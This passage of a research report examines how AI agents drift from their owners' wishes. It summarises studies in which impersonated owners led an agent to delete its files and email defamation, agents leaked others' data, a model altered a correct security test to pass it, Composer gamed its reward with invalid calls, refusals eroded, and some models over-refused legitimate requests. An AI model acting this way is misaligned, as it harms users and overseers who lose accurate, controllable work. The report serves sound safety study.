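Some agents that held their goal under pressure could still be redirected. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini adopted a new goal when the system prompt changed, but they followed the system prompt in every run when a user told them to do otherwise. An operator could therefore remove a bad goal by editing the prompt, but a user who noticed the harm might not be able to stop it by asking.

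## Agents with memory that mistake who their owner is

An operator can overrule other people only if the agent knows who the operator is. The trading agents could rely on the system prompt for this, but an assistant that takes messages by chat and email has to work out which of the people writing to it is its owner. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) set up six such assistants with persistent memory. For two weeks in February 2026, twenty AI researchers talked to them and tried to make them fail.

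### Six agents and eleven cases

The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source framework that connects a language model to messaging accounts, files and a command line. Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn used Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, while Doug and Mira used Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own virtual machine and could rewrite any of its files, including its operating instructions.

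Shapira and colleagues define an agent's owner as the person who sets it up and keeps administrative control over it, and everyone else as a non-owner. They describe eleven cases, the last of which took place after the two weeks.

| Case | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ash disabled its own mail program to protect a non-owner's secret, but the email survived on the provider's server |
| 2 | Agents ran commands and handed over email records for non-owners |
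| 3 | Jarvis refused to reveal its owner's social security number, then forwarded the email containing it |
| 4 | Ash and Flux answered each other for about an hour at a non-owner's request |
| 5 | A non-owner's large attachments put the owner's mail server out of action |
| 6 | The company behind Quinn's model cut off its answers on politically sensitive topics |
| 7 | Ash gave in to escalating demands from a researcher whose name it had published |
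| 8 | Ash took a non-owner for its owner and deleted its own files |
| 9 | Doug taught Mira to download research papers |
| 10 | Ash followed rules in a document that a non-owner could edit |
| 11 | Ash again took a non-owner for its owner and emailed a defamatory claim to its contacts |

The study was exploratory and gives no failure rates. It aimed to show that certain failures can happen, which requires only one example of each, and the researchers did not document every unsuccessful attempt. Both cases of mistaken ownership involved Ash, so they don't show whether the agents running on Claude would have made the same mistake.

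### How an agent works out who its owner is

OpenClaw stores information for an agent in text files. One describes the user, including their name, how they like to be addressed and their time zone. Others contain the agent's operating instructions, name and character. OpenClaw places these files in the context on every turn. Another file holds long-term memories, such as preferences and important decisions. Shapira and colleagues note that this file loads only in private conversations. On Discord, the chat service the agents mainly used, each message also comes with a display name, which people can change, and a fixed user ID.

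A file can record that the owner's name is Chris, but the model still has to determine whether the Chris now writing is the owner. In practice, the goal "serve the owner" refers to whoever best fits the stored description and the current evidence.

An example with invented numbers shows how an agent can mistake somebody else for its owner. Suppose the agent starts with odds of 10 to 1 against a new contact being its owner. The display name matches, which is 20 times as likely if the contact is the owner, and the tone is familiar, which is 3 times as likely. The odds are now 6 to 1 in favour. If the agent also sees a user ID that it associates with somebody else, which is 1,000 times less likely if the contact is the owner, the odds become about 167 to 1 against. Throughout, the agent takes its owner to be the person who set it up.

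An agent can even misread evidence about itself. In case 4, Flux saw its own earlier messages in a shared channel, mistook them for messages from a second copy of itself, and began posting its source code to compare itself with the copy. The confusion took about six minutes to resolve.

### A false owner in a new channel

In case 8, a researcher repeatedly asked Ash for sensitive information about other people. Ash refused and said such requests should go to Chris, its owner. When the researcher came back in the same channel under the display name "Chris", Ash noticed that the user ID had not changed and refused again.

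The same researcher then contacted Ash under the same name in a new private channel, and Ash accepted them as its owner. Ash no longer had the earlier conversation or its own warnings about this person. It relied mainly on the display name and tone and checked nothing further. On the researcher's instructions, it deleted the files that held its memory, character and tool settings, took a new name and reassigned administrative access.

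The false identity carried over to the new channel without Ash's earlier reasons for doubting it. A warning in the long-term memory file might have helped, since that file loads in private conversations, though the researchers found memory between sessions fairly unreliable. The mistake could also affect later decisions about who the owner was, because an agent's files are part of its evidence. Once they name a new administrator, the real owner may no longer match that evidence.

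Case 11 involved the same kind of impersonation. Ash received a false emergency report accusing a named person and a request to spread it widely. Ash emailed its contacts and tried to post the accusation on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, but could not because its account was temporarily suspended.

### Requests from known non-owners

Most of the other failures did not depend on a false identity. In case 2, Mira and Doug carried out most of a researcher's requests to list, move and transfer files, although their owner was someone else, Andy, and the work did not benefit him.

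Ash first listed only the four messages that another researcher had sent. After he said that he was short of time and that some of his colleagues' emails were relevant, Ash widened the search to everyone's emails. It gave him a list of 124, most of which had nothing to do with him, and then the contents of nine. Ash also had no memory of their earlier conversation in another channel, so he supplied a transcript, which Ash accepted as a record of what it had done.

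In case 3, a researcher mentioned Jarvis's owner by name and claimed that his team needed help with a project. Jarvis refused a direct request for the social security number but forwarded whole emails that included the number and bank details. The wording of the request affected Jarvis's response more than who made it.

Ash could still put its owner first. In case 7, after Ash published six researchers' names without their consent, one of them rejected every remedy it offered. Ash deleted names from its memory and eventually agreed to leave the server. More than an hour later, its owner, Chris, told it that it could stay and should remove anyone who wanted it gone, and Ash immediately agreed to stay. Ash had known who its owner was, but this did little to limit what it conceded to the researcher until Chris intervened.

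### Cases in which the agents resisted

The study also describes five cases in which agents resisted. In three of them, the agent seems to have refused mainly because of what it was asked to do. One agent refused to spread disguised malicious instructions to other agents, Ash refused to forge an email's sender, and Jarvis refused to alter stored emails that it had already shown to the same researcher.

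In case 16, a researcher separately asked the agents Doug and Mira to move a file. Doug refused and Mira complied, although both ran on the same model. Doug later pointed out to Mira that the researcher had made the same series of requests to both of them, and Mira said it would stop complying. But Shapira and colleagues found no lasting record of this decision in Mira's memory files, so Mira may not have followed it in later sessions.

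Case 15 was a less convincing success. A researcher emailed Doug and Mira, claiming to be Andy and saying that an impostor had taken over his accounts. Both agents correctly rejected the claim, but they checked it by messaging Andy's Discord account. An impostor in control of that account would also have said that everything was fine.

Both agents refused every other form of proof the researcher offered, so a real owner who had lost access to the account could not have regained the agents' trust. In effect, the agents treated whoever controlled the account as the owner. Control of the account is usually a reliable sign of who the owner is, but not when someone has stolen the account.

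### Applying the correction test

In case 8, Ash had the right criterion but misidentified a person. The shared channel provides a rough correction test. There, Ash saw the conflicting user ID and refused the same researcher, who was using the same name. Ash had also become suspicious of that researcher by then, so the ID may not have been the only reason for the refusal. A cleaner test would restore Ash to the private channel and add only the researcher's true identity.

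In case 2, Mira already knew that the researcher was not Andy, so telling Mira this would have added nothing. The behaviour looks more like serving whoever is speaking than mistaking who the owner is. Shapira and colleagues argue that agents tend to satisfy whoever speaks most urgently, recently or coercively, because they have no reliable model of whom they serve and what they owe to others. However, an agent can help a visitor without treating the visitor as its owner, just as a human receptionist can do favours for visitors without forgetting who the employer is.

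It is also unclear whether anything changed after release, since Mira may have been equally willing to help strangers from the start. If the tester is the only person an agent talks to, "serve the owner" and "serve the speaker" refer to the same person, and testing can't show which goal the agent has. The agent could then fail with its first visitor without any reference shift.

Models do better when their instructions make the roles clear. Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, had 13 models represent one person while talking to another, such as a buyer trying to discover a seller's lowest price. Nine models failed the person they represented in about 20% of trials or fewer. Three failed in more than half, mostly by refusing that person's legitimate requests. These results suggest that most of the models could apply the right criterion, though not reliably. (Li works for Pine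 AI, which sells agents that handle disputes for customers.)

*Whose Credential Is It?* (2026) tested more directly what happens when an agent's memory leaves out who owns a login. Seven models carried out tasks in simulated apps, such as shopping and email, where each user had an account. The researchers replaced one of the current user's logins in memory with another person's working login. When the memory presented that login as the user's own record and did not name its owner, each model used it in 28 to 33 of 35 runs.

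They then compared two versions of a more neutral note, identical except that one named the owner of every login. Adding the names reduced misuse from 92 to 1 of 305 paired runs. The models seem to have been trying to use the right person's account, and the names corrected their mistake about whose login it was. Three of the seven models had rarely misused a login even when the neutral note gave no names, so the comparison shows little about them.

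Models sometimes used another person's login even when the context showed who owned it. In another version, the memory still presented the logins as the user's own and encouraged the model to use them, but a tag at the end of each line named the real owner. Claude Sonnet 5 used the wrong login in 28 of 35 runs, while Grok 4.7 never did. In one run, DeepSeek's model ignored the tag and bought earbuds with another person's saved card. It passed all nine of the task's official checks, so a tester who checked only for task completion would have missed the harm.

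These rates come from a deliberately difficult test. An ordinary shared memory often retrieved other people's logins, but the models almost never acted on them.

### Would proper credentials solve the problem?

One could object that Ash's mistake was an ordinary authentication failure. According to OpenClaw's guidance, the software is meant for one trusted operator per installation and does not protect mutually hostile users from one another. Later guidance also allows a team whose members trust each other. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that they did not follow the security recommendations. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) similarly describes failures to trace an agent's actions to an accountable person as a control gap that mature technology can close.

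This reply is largely right about cases 8 and 11. A program outside the model could compare a sender's user ID with the registered owner's and block privileged actions if the two did not match, even if the model mistook the sender for the owner. Shapira and colleagues suggest putting the owner's ID in the agent's instructions, but consider this a partial fix because other services may not provide a stable ID. They also argue that a language model receives instructions and data as the same kind of text, so misleading text could still influence it after authentication, which is a good reason not to let the model make the final check.

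Credentials would help less in case 2, where the agents already knew that the researchers were not their owners. The agents also needed rules about what non-owners could ask for. Access controls could enforce some of these rules, for example by blocking non-owners from the owner's mailbox. But an assistant that answers email has to do some things for other people, and it may still have to judge which requests would harm its owner.

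Credentials also don't determine how much authority the agent should give to what it reads. In case 10, a non-owner persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for its Discord server and to store a link to it in memory. The non-owner later added instructions to the document, including one to try to get other agents to shut down, so the link in Ash's memory now led to different rules. In the later version of the study, Ash refused about half the time, but eventually complied in every case after the non-owner reworded the instructions.

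*SAFE-Mem* (2026) describes a more general form of this problem, in which an agent saves something from an outside document and later treats it as its owner's preference or permission. This can happen even if software reliably records where every input came from. Owner labels can also be wrong. When So and colleagues labeled a login with the wrong owner, much of the misuse returned, so they recommend taking owner labels from an authenticated source.

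Even a correctly identified owner can give conflicting instructions. Suppose Ruth tells her AI assistant in March never to send her client list outside the firm, even if she later asks it to in a hurry. In June, she logs in with valid credentials, says she is late for a deadline and asks it to send the list to a supplier. Her credentials show that both instructions are hers, but not which one should take priority.

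If the assistant always follows Ruth's latest instruction, it will discard a precaution she took for exactly this situation, but always following the earlier one would prevent her from ever changing her mind. The assistant could remind her of what she said in March and ask her to confirm the new request, but she made it because she was in a hurry and may confirm it for the same reason.

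## Notes and conclusions an agent carries from one session to the next

The instruction Ruth gave in March can protect her in June only if the assistant still has it in roughly the same form. An assistant with persistent memory rarely keeps a user's exact words. It writes a note about them, later condenses that note with others to save space, searches its notes when a new task arrives, and acts on what the search returns. The instruction can change at each step, even if the assistant knows exactly who its owner is.

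When the agent writes a note, it may leave out the circumstances that prompted a user's wish or the exceptions to it. When it summarises its notes, it rewords text it has already reworded, often without access to the original. A search returns notes that resemble the new task, so it can return an old wish without a later correction, or one that was never meant for that task. Finally, the agent has to interpret the notes it finds, and it can apply even an accurate one too widely.

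### A wish after three summaries

Suppose Ruth asks the assistant not to interrupt her in client meetings this week unless something is urgent. Over the next month, the assistant summarises its notes three times.

| Stage | Text in memory | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| First note | Ruth prefers not to be interrupted in client meetings this week, unless it is urgent | Nothing important |
| First summary | Ruth prefers not to be interrupted | The occasion, time limit and exception disappeared |
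| Second summary | Avoid interrupting Ruth | A preference became an instruction |
| Third summary | Do not contact the user | The instruction grew to cover all contact |

Each step looks like reasonable editing. Then a supplier emails new bank details for a large invoice. Ruth would want a phone call, and the first note would have allowed one. The assistant has only the third summary, so it pays without asking.

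The assistant still aims to do what Ruth wants, so its criterion is the same, but it is wrong about what she wants. A correction test would be to show it her original message. If it then rings her, the mistaken belief was probably the cause. If it understands the message and still pays without asking, it may now be following the note as a rule regardless of what Ruth wants, which would be a change of criterion.

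*Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of change semantic drift. In its example, repeated summarizing changes an agent's record of a user from liking mildly spicy food to loving very spicy food, and the agent suggests ghost pepper wings. Both examples are invented, but researchers have observed agents making a similar leap in a single step.

### What agents wrote after "no need to check with me"

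In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) had five Claude models carry out minor coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. When a model asked for confirmation, the user told it to stop asking. The model then finished the chore and wrote a note for future sessions. In one note, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote that the user did not want to confirm actions, and ended with "Just proceed."

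In a new session, the models read their notes and faced simulated tasks with much higher stakes. A model that looked around would find a reason to consult the user before doing something irreversible. The table shows how often each model went ahead without asking in 100 everyday situations, such as housing and immigration matters. In the transcript condition, the model saw the full original conversation instead of its note.

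| Model | No memory | Transcript | Own note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.4% | 33.7% | 79.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.6% | 22.6% | 57.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.9% | 13.7% | 39.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.3% | 17.0% | 16.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.3% | 2.9% | 4.8% |

Liang and colleagues distinguish errors in writing a memory from errors in reading it. If the memory covers situations that the original exchange did not, the agent overgeneralised when it wrote the memory. If the agent acts on the memory in a situation the memory doesn't cover, it overgeneralised when it read it. A transcript repeats the exchange exactly, so it covers the same situations, and any harm it causes must come from how the agent reads it. Sonnet 4.6 made reading errors in about a third of the everyday tasks.

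The transcript condition is rather like a correction test, because it replaces the agent's version of the user's wishes with the user's own words. This removed more than half of Sonnet 4.6's unsafe actions, so a mistaken understanding of those wishes probably caused many of them. The rest need another explanation, and for Opus 4.8 the transcript did no better than the note. On tasks where the agent worked through a batch of decisions that somebody had already reviewed, transcripts did at least as much harm as notes for three of the five models.

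A judge model rated 93% of 599 notes as broader than the instructions behind them. But notes with fairly narrow wording still led to unsafe actions in 79% of episodes, compared with 86% for the broadest. Someone who checked notes only by reading them would miss much of the risk.

Agents also turned a temporary priority into a lasting goal. When the user asked a model to prioritise speed on one task, each model recorded this as a standing goal in at least 77% of its notes, and only 32 of 575 notes tied it to that task.

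In another experiment, the models repaired outdated software tests and recorded how they had done it. They then met a correct test that had caught a real security fault. Sonnet 5 altered the test so that it no longer detected the fault in 82% of episodes with its notes, 3% with no memory and 1% with transcripts, so the notes caused almost all of the harm. With them, the model applied "Fix the failing test", which had previously referred to incorrect tests, to a correct one. The notes probably changed the model's picture of the situation by encouraging it to assume that the program was correct.

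Other notes affected how strictly the models judged. After users complained that lenient feedback had hurt them, Opus 4.7 claimed to find flaws in about 60% of sound arguments, up from about 1%. Its criterion for a flawed argument may have changed, or it may have been trying to give users the harsh feedback it thought they wanted.

Liang and colleagues designed the high-stakes tasks to bring out the problem, and most of the models came from one developer. The results show that harmless exchanges can cause these failures, but not how often this happens with real users.

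### Measuring drift, and missing a reversal

Lam and colleagues propose to measure semantic drift by comparing an agent's current memory with a reference record of what originally happened. A program called an embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, arranged so that texts with similar content get similar lists. If M_T is the memory after T updates, K the reference record and E the embedding, the drift is

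δ = 1 − sim(E(M_T), E(K))

The similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, treated as vectors a and b:

sim(a, b) = a · b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

When the vectors point the same way, the similarity is 1 and the drift is 0. A perfect reference record is an ideal, so in practice an unchangeable log of the raw exchanges would stand in for it.

The formula adds up agreement across all the numbers, so two texts on the same topic can score as similar even if they give opposite instructions. Suppose an embedding has only three numbers, for how much a text concerns contact, how much it concerns payments, and whether it allows contact (positive) or forbids it (negative). "Contact Ruth about payments" might be (5, 5, 1) and "Do not contact Ruth about payments" (5, 5, −1). Their similarity is 49/51, or 0.96, so the drift is 0.04. The harmless shortened version "Contact Ruth" might be (5, 2, 1),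 which gives a drift of 0.08, twice that of the reversal.

Real embeddings have many more dimensions, and an embedding that gave more weight to negation would be better at detecting a reversed line. But if the comparison covers the whole memory at once, reversing one line among hundreds will still barely affect the score.

Lam and colleagues also suggest rejecting any new note that contradicts a protected set of core facts. That might catch an outright reversal, but it would be less reliable for Ruth's wish, because each summary is broader than the one before without contradicting it. The last summary does contradict her original exception for urgent matters, but the check would catch this only if somebody had protected that exception.

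Lam and colleagues also propose rebuilding the memory from the raw log at intervals, though they did not test any part of their proposal. If each update adds at most ε of drift, T updates can add up to Tε. Rebuilding every N updates limits the accumulated drift to about Nε, plus any error left by the rebuilding. With ε = 0.001, a thousand updates could add a drift of 1, while rebuilding every 20 would keep it near 0.02. The proof assumes that rebuilding restores the original meaning. This may not hold, because Liang's agents overgeneralised immediately after the original exchange, and an agent rebuilding its memory from a log might make the same mistake.

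### Old facts that win over new ones

An agent can also act on a stale or incomplete version of a fact even when the relevant information is in its context. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026) call this state drift in *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?*. "State" here means the current facts, rules and decisions in a task, not the agent's internal state. For example, Ruth changes her bank in May, and in June the assistant has both account numbers in its context but uses the old one. Its criterion for "Ruth's account" is the same, but its belief about which account is hers is out of date.

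To find such cases, language-model judges examined wrong answers from existing memory tests. They labelled a failure as state drift only after ruling out other explanations, such as a missing fact, a misunderstood question, a badly formatted answer, or a reasoning error that started from the correct value.

The clearest evidence of state drift comes from a version of the LongMemEval test that puts every necessary fact in the context. DeepSeek-V4-Flash got 36 of 306 questions wrong, and judges from two model families agreed that 16 of these failures were state drift (44.4% of the failures and about 5% of all questions). On MemoryArena, another test, state drift accounted for 63.5% of failures in shopping tasks, 38.5% in search tasks and 19.0% in travel planning, where misunderstanding the task was more common.

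These rates are upper limits, because human annotators labelled fewer failures as drift than the model judges did. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, two passes by the judges agreed at 0.67 on LongMemEval, but a judge from another model family agreed with them at only 0.37. The judges also disagreed about why the agent had used the wrong value.

The context was complete in all 16 drift failures, so better retrieval could not have prevented them. Letting the model reason before answering did not help either. Its accuracy on 50 questions fell from 84% to 76%, which could be due to chance.

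A record of which facts were still current helped more. Fan and colleagues built a set of 234 long conversations in which facts, rules and decisions change. With the whole conversation in its context, DeepSeek answered 14.9% of the questions correctly, and the best retrieval system raised this to 20.5%. A memory that marked replaced facts and flagged conclusions that depended on them raised it to 36.3%. Fan and colleagues designed that memory around the errors they had built into the conversations, so they treat the gain as an upper limit too.

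### Safety behaviour as memories accumulate

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) introduced the term "misevolution" for harmful changes that arise as an agent improves itself. One agent in the study solved ordinary programming problems and stored the strategies that had worked. With these strategies in its context but no change to its weights, it refused 54.4% of harmful coding requests, down from 99.4%, and the success rate of such requests rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

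Telling this agent to treat its memories as references and decide for itself brought refusals back up to 66.9%. The instruction contained no facts about the harmful requests, so part of the original decline in refusals probably came from the memories crowding out the goal of avoiding harm, which could happen without any change in what the agent considered harmful.

A simulated customer-service agent failed more suddenly. Its behaviour was stable until, between rounds 50 and 60, it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It then began to treat refunds as a way to get high ratings, and its safety collapsed. "Good service" had come to refer to whatever earned a high rating. The agent may have been right that refunds pleased customers, so this looks more like a change in its criterion for good service than in its picture of the world. This is only one simulation, though, and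 Shao and colleagues tested the agent with just ten questions at a time.

It is difficult to show that memory gradually makes an agent less safe, because the agent's work changes over the same period. In tests with emails from the American energy company Enron before its collapse, *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) found that violations mounted even for an agent with no memory. The researchers therefore saved an agent's memory at successive points and put the same questions to each saved version. They counted a violation only if an agent without memory answered safely and they could trace the unsafe content to something stored in memory.

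Violations generally rose as harmless records accumulated. In a simulated medical practice and a university registrar's office, memory systems that searched widely and kept records for a long time reached violation rates of about 30% to 50%. A system that kept only recent exchanges often stayed between 10% and 20%. Shuffling the records did not remove the trend. However, the test questions had already caused trouble in a pilot run, so the rates don't describe ordinary use.

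Systems that relied on summaries tended to do worse. In one example, a system read in its emails that one employee would receive £15,000 in severance pay and another £25,000. It summarised this as a range for European staff, then promised a third employee £20,000, which no single email supported.

Al-Tawaha and colleagues also tested agents on OpenClaw and a similar platform. Each agent had a stored note describing an unsafe way of working, and the researchers added more and more harmless notes around it. In all seven combinations of model and platform, the agents exposed passwords and other credentials more often as the harmless notes accumulated. Since the unsafe note stayed the same, the best explanation may be that safety instructions lost influence among the other text, and that loss of influence would not be a shift in what the agents' goals refer to.

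The rise in unsafe behaviour can also be small. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), an agent built on the Qwen3-32B model worked through more than 800 steps of harmless web tasks. Its unsafe rate on a separate test rose from about 52% to just over 55% and never returned to its starting level.

*MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested agents whose memories had been deliberately filled with misleading entries. Its results are little guide to ordinary use, but they show how well some remedies work. One large Qwen3 model gave misled answers to 76.9% of questions in the first round. Safety instructions reduced this to 49.1%, and adding a tool for correcting memories reduced it to 20.4%. On tasks that involved using other software, the same remedies reduced the rate only from 77.1% to 69.5%.

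### Conclusions about the agent's own goals

Nobody in these experiments asked the agents to reconsider their goals. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* forecasts a more deliberate change, in which agents reason about their goals and save their conclusions. One route is value systematisation, which the researcher Richard Ngo defines as an agent coming to see its earlier values as instances of a simpler, broader value. Some people have done this by moving from common-sense morality to utilitarianism, which replaces many moral rules with the single aim of maximising welfare.

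An office assistant might reason in the same way about Ruth's requests to file early, keep meetings short and leave her alone at dinner, and decide that they are all really about saving her time. This interpretation gives the same answers as before in familiar cases, but it also settles new ones, such as whether to sign a routine form in her name. The assistant would then have changed its criterion for helping Ruth without learning any new facts about her.

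According to the essay, some of these changes will probably be welcome, such as extending moral concern to animals, but others could be terrible. For example, an agent might come to believe that ending suffering justifies mass murder.

A new belief about the world can start the process. The essay's example is the agent described earlier, which values conscious welfare and then adopts eliminativism, the view that consciousness as people ordinarily conceive it does not exist. Taken literally, "protect conscious beings" now refers to nothing, so the agent needs a new criterion to keep the goal at all. The essay notes that human philosophers who regard consciousness as an illusion often still value it in the everyday sense, but an agent might not.

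If an agent stores a conclusion in memory, the conclusion could shape every later session instead of disappearing when the current one ends. The agent might then read it without the argument that led to it, much as Ruth's assistant read "do not contact the user" without her exception.

### Whether agents will question their highest goals

The essay acknowledges that several researchers disagree with its view that agents will reflect on their goals. The argument against this view is that an agent benefits from thinking about how to reach a goal, but not from asking whether the goal is worth reaching. Developers may also build agents that don't question their instructions. Such an assistant would look for better ways to do Ruth's accounts without asking why it should serve her.

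In reply, the essay argues that good planning includes abandoning subgoals that aren't worth pursuing, so a capable agent has to learn to question some goals. The essay concedes that it is less obvious whether the agent would also question its highest goals, but lists several things that could prompt it to: a conflict between goals such as helpfulness and honesty, an unfamiliar situation in which nobody has settled what people want, a new view of the world, or a request from the developer.

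The last of these prompts already happens. In its constitution for Claude, which describes the values it wants its models to have, Anthropic says it hopes Claude will reflect on its core values and come to endorse them. This makes some reflection on high-level goals likely, but an agent that reflects when invited may still never revise a goal in the middle of its work. The other prompts are less certain to lead to reflection. For example, an agent could resolve a conflict between goals by following its developer's order of priority, without asking why that order is right. According to the essay itself, thorough training in good character would plausibly prevent reflection from ever dramatically overriding an agent's values.

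The essay supports its forecast with arguments and comparisons to human philosophers, but gives no cases of agents that revised their highest goals and stored the result. Memory would still matter even if the sceptics are right about those goals, because Liang's agents turned one request for speed into a standing goal just by writing a careless note.

### Spread through shared memory

When several agents read and write the same memory, one agent's conclusion can become the starting point for the rest. Teams of coding agents already share instruction files. The essay predicts that future agents will share whole banks of memories, and that goals and values will spread through these banks.

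The spread observed so far has depended on humans. Some chatbot characters, known as "spiral personas", have persuaded users to start new chats with the same character and to post text online that helps others recreate it. Agents with a shared memory could pass on such text themselves.

The essay draws on an argument by the researcher Alex Mallen about which values would spread most. An agent that only wants to finish its current task has little reason to influence later agents, while one that wants lasting influence has a strong reason to give them the same aim. Deliberate attempts to shape other agents through memory would therefore come mostly from agents that want lasting influence, and Mallen considers most aims of that kind dangerous.

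A goal could also spread by accident. If fifty assistants shared a file containing "do not contact the user", all fifty might stop asking before making payments, though none had tried to influence the others. This is still a forecast, but it requires only a shared file and the kind of overbroad note that Liang's agents routinely wrote.

Stored text is also easy for agents to copy. The essay describes how an agent could copy the files that define its personality and start new agents from them, without stealing a model's weights. It again presents this as a threat, not as something observed.

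## Models whose weights are updated while in use

Besides keeping notes, some systems learn by updating their weights during use, so the version people are using is no longer the one that passed the tests.

Updating a model's weights while it is in use is technically training. This report still covers it because nobody orders a new training run. An automatic process repeatedly turns what users do into rewards and adjusts the weights as part of running the service.

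### Which systems do this

Cursor, which makes a code editor, uses reinforcement learning (RL) to update the models in two of its products while they are in use. RL is training that makes rewarded actions more likely. One of these products, Cursor Tab, predicts and suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. It handles more than 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain write in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that Cursor takes 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect the data for the next update.

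Composer is Cursor's coding agent, which edits files and runs commands. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a training cycle that takes about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens of usage data, converts users' responses into rewards, and adjusts all the model's weights. It then runs its test suites on the new version and releases it if the tests show no significant regression.

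Composer is a borderline case. Cursor tests every version, so the process resembles the old sequence of train, freeze, evaluate and deploy, repeated several times a day. But the training data come from whatever users happen to do, and a five-hour cycle leaves little time for lengthy safety tests.

Other examples are closer to research. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source code-completion model that learns from whether the user presses Tab within ten seconds. In January 2026, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative wrote that continual learning at scale had not reached frontier models. *Angles of attack for continual learning safety* still treats continual learning as a capability that language models largely lack.

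*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* predicts that AI companies will probably not offer the public an agent whose weights can change without limit in ways nobody can interpret. Companies might instead use such agents internally and release tested snapshots. It also predicts that open-source developers will be less restrained, which could pressure companies to follow.

### How a reward can change what "serve the user" means

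Tab's reward is simple enough to work through. In the simplified version that Jackson and colleagues give, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the user accepts with probability p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by showing a suggestion whenever p is above 25%. The suggestion's quality affects the formula only through whether the user accepts it.

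Suppose Ruth's office assistant learned from the same reward. A client wants to claim an expense that the tax office will probably refuse. Ruth accepts only 40% of draft replies that warn the client, because a warning means an awkward phone call, but she accepts 70% of smoother drafts that omit it. Each warning she sends saves her £100 of later work on average, and each smooth reply costs her £50.

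| Draft | Chance that Ruth accepts | Expected reward | Average benefit to Ruth |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the warning | 40% | 0.15 | £40 |
| Without the warning | 70% | 0.45 | −£35 |

The smooth draft earns three times the reward and leaves Ruth worse off. Suppose the assistant writes the smooth draft with probability q = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), where θ is a single adjustable weight that starts at 0, making q 50%. Policy gradient, the training method that Cursor uses for Tab, moves the weights in the direction that raises the average reward. In this example, the average reward rises with θ at a rate of q(1 − q) × (0.45 − 0.15), or 0.075 at the start. With a step size of 1, the first update raises q to about 52%. By the 45th, q is above 90%, although Ruth never asked for smoother drafts and no single update made much difference.

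It is not possible to tell from the drafts alone what the assistant has learned. It may have come to believe that such claims usually succeed. If so, it should start including the warning again after being shown the tax office's refusals. If it knows that the claim will fail and still omits the warning, its criterion may have changed, so that "serve Ruth" now refers to whatever Ruth will accept. Or the updates may have given it a habit of omitting the warning that operates independently of the goal.

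Composer has found ways to earn reward without doing its job. Cursor used to discard training examples in which the agent made an invalid call to a tool, such as a malformed command to read a file. Composer learned to make invalid calls when it was likely to fail, because discarded examples carried no penalty. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, since it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. Cursor noticed that the number of edits was falling and changed the reward.

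Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder with real users than in a simulated test. They also argue that if the reward captures what users want, a model that earns more of it is a better model, and each attempt to cheat works like a bug report. This holds only for faults that users notice. Ruth would not report the smooth draft, because she accepts it without seeing the harm it will do her.

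Rewards that arrive later would help, because people would have had time to discover mistakes. In Cursor's comparison for Composer 1.5, the share of edits that stayed in the codebase rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. The results for Tab also look harmless. The new version makes 21% fewer suggestions, and users accept them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, the number of accepted suggestions should have barely changed, and the model seems mainly to have learned when not to make a suggestion.

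The same process could affect "avoid harm". In a scenario from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a coding assistant refuses a request and the user replies that they are a security professional. Most people who say this are legitimate, so a model that learns from users' satisfaction will refuse less often, including when a user is lying. The refusal rate measured in testing would then be out of date, even though the model had learned something true about users in general.

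### An agent that learns to disguise homework

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* cites the research system in *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) as arguably an existing case of bad incentives during use. The researchers trained an OpenClaw agent on its conversations with simulated users, including a student who had the agent do maths homework and didn't want the result to look AI-written.

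After each of the agent's replies, a second model judges several times, based on what the user does next, whether the reply was good, bad or neither. The majority judgement sets a reward of +1, −1 or 0. If the user's message contains a correction, the second model condenses it into a hint. The system computes how the agent would have answered given the hint, and adjusts the agent's weights towards that answer. The system updates the weights after every 16 samples.

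The student asked for a revision whenever a reply contained bold text, numbered lists or other signs of AI. A simulated teaching assistant wanted detailed grading, and a simulated teacher wanted friendly comments. Wang and colleagues counted how many sessions passed before the agent's first reply met a user's preference three times in a row without a reminder. When the three users shared one model, this took 11.6 sessions for the student and an average of 10.3 across all three users. With a separate model for each user, it took 19.2 sessions for the student and an average of 15.0.

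For the student, "serve the user" still referred to the same thing, because the student wanted the disguise. The shared model is more troubling because what the agent learned from the student went into the same weights that served the teacher, who would presumably object. The preferences also had crude definitions. Grading counted as too thin if it was under 100 tokens, and a comment counted as friendly if it included phrases such as "well done!", so an agent could learn to meet both definitions without grading more carefully or being kinder.

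Wang and colleagues measured how fast the agent picked up preferences, so their results don't show whether learning to disguise homework makes it more deceptive in other work.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Evidence on that question comes from ordinary fine-tuning. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code without warning the user. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

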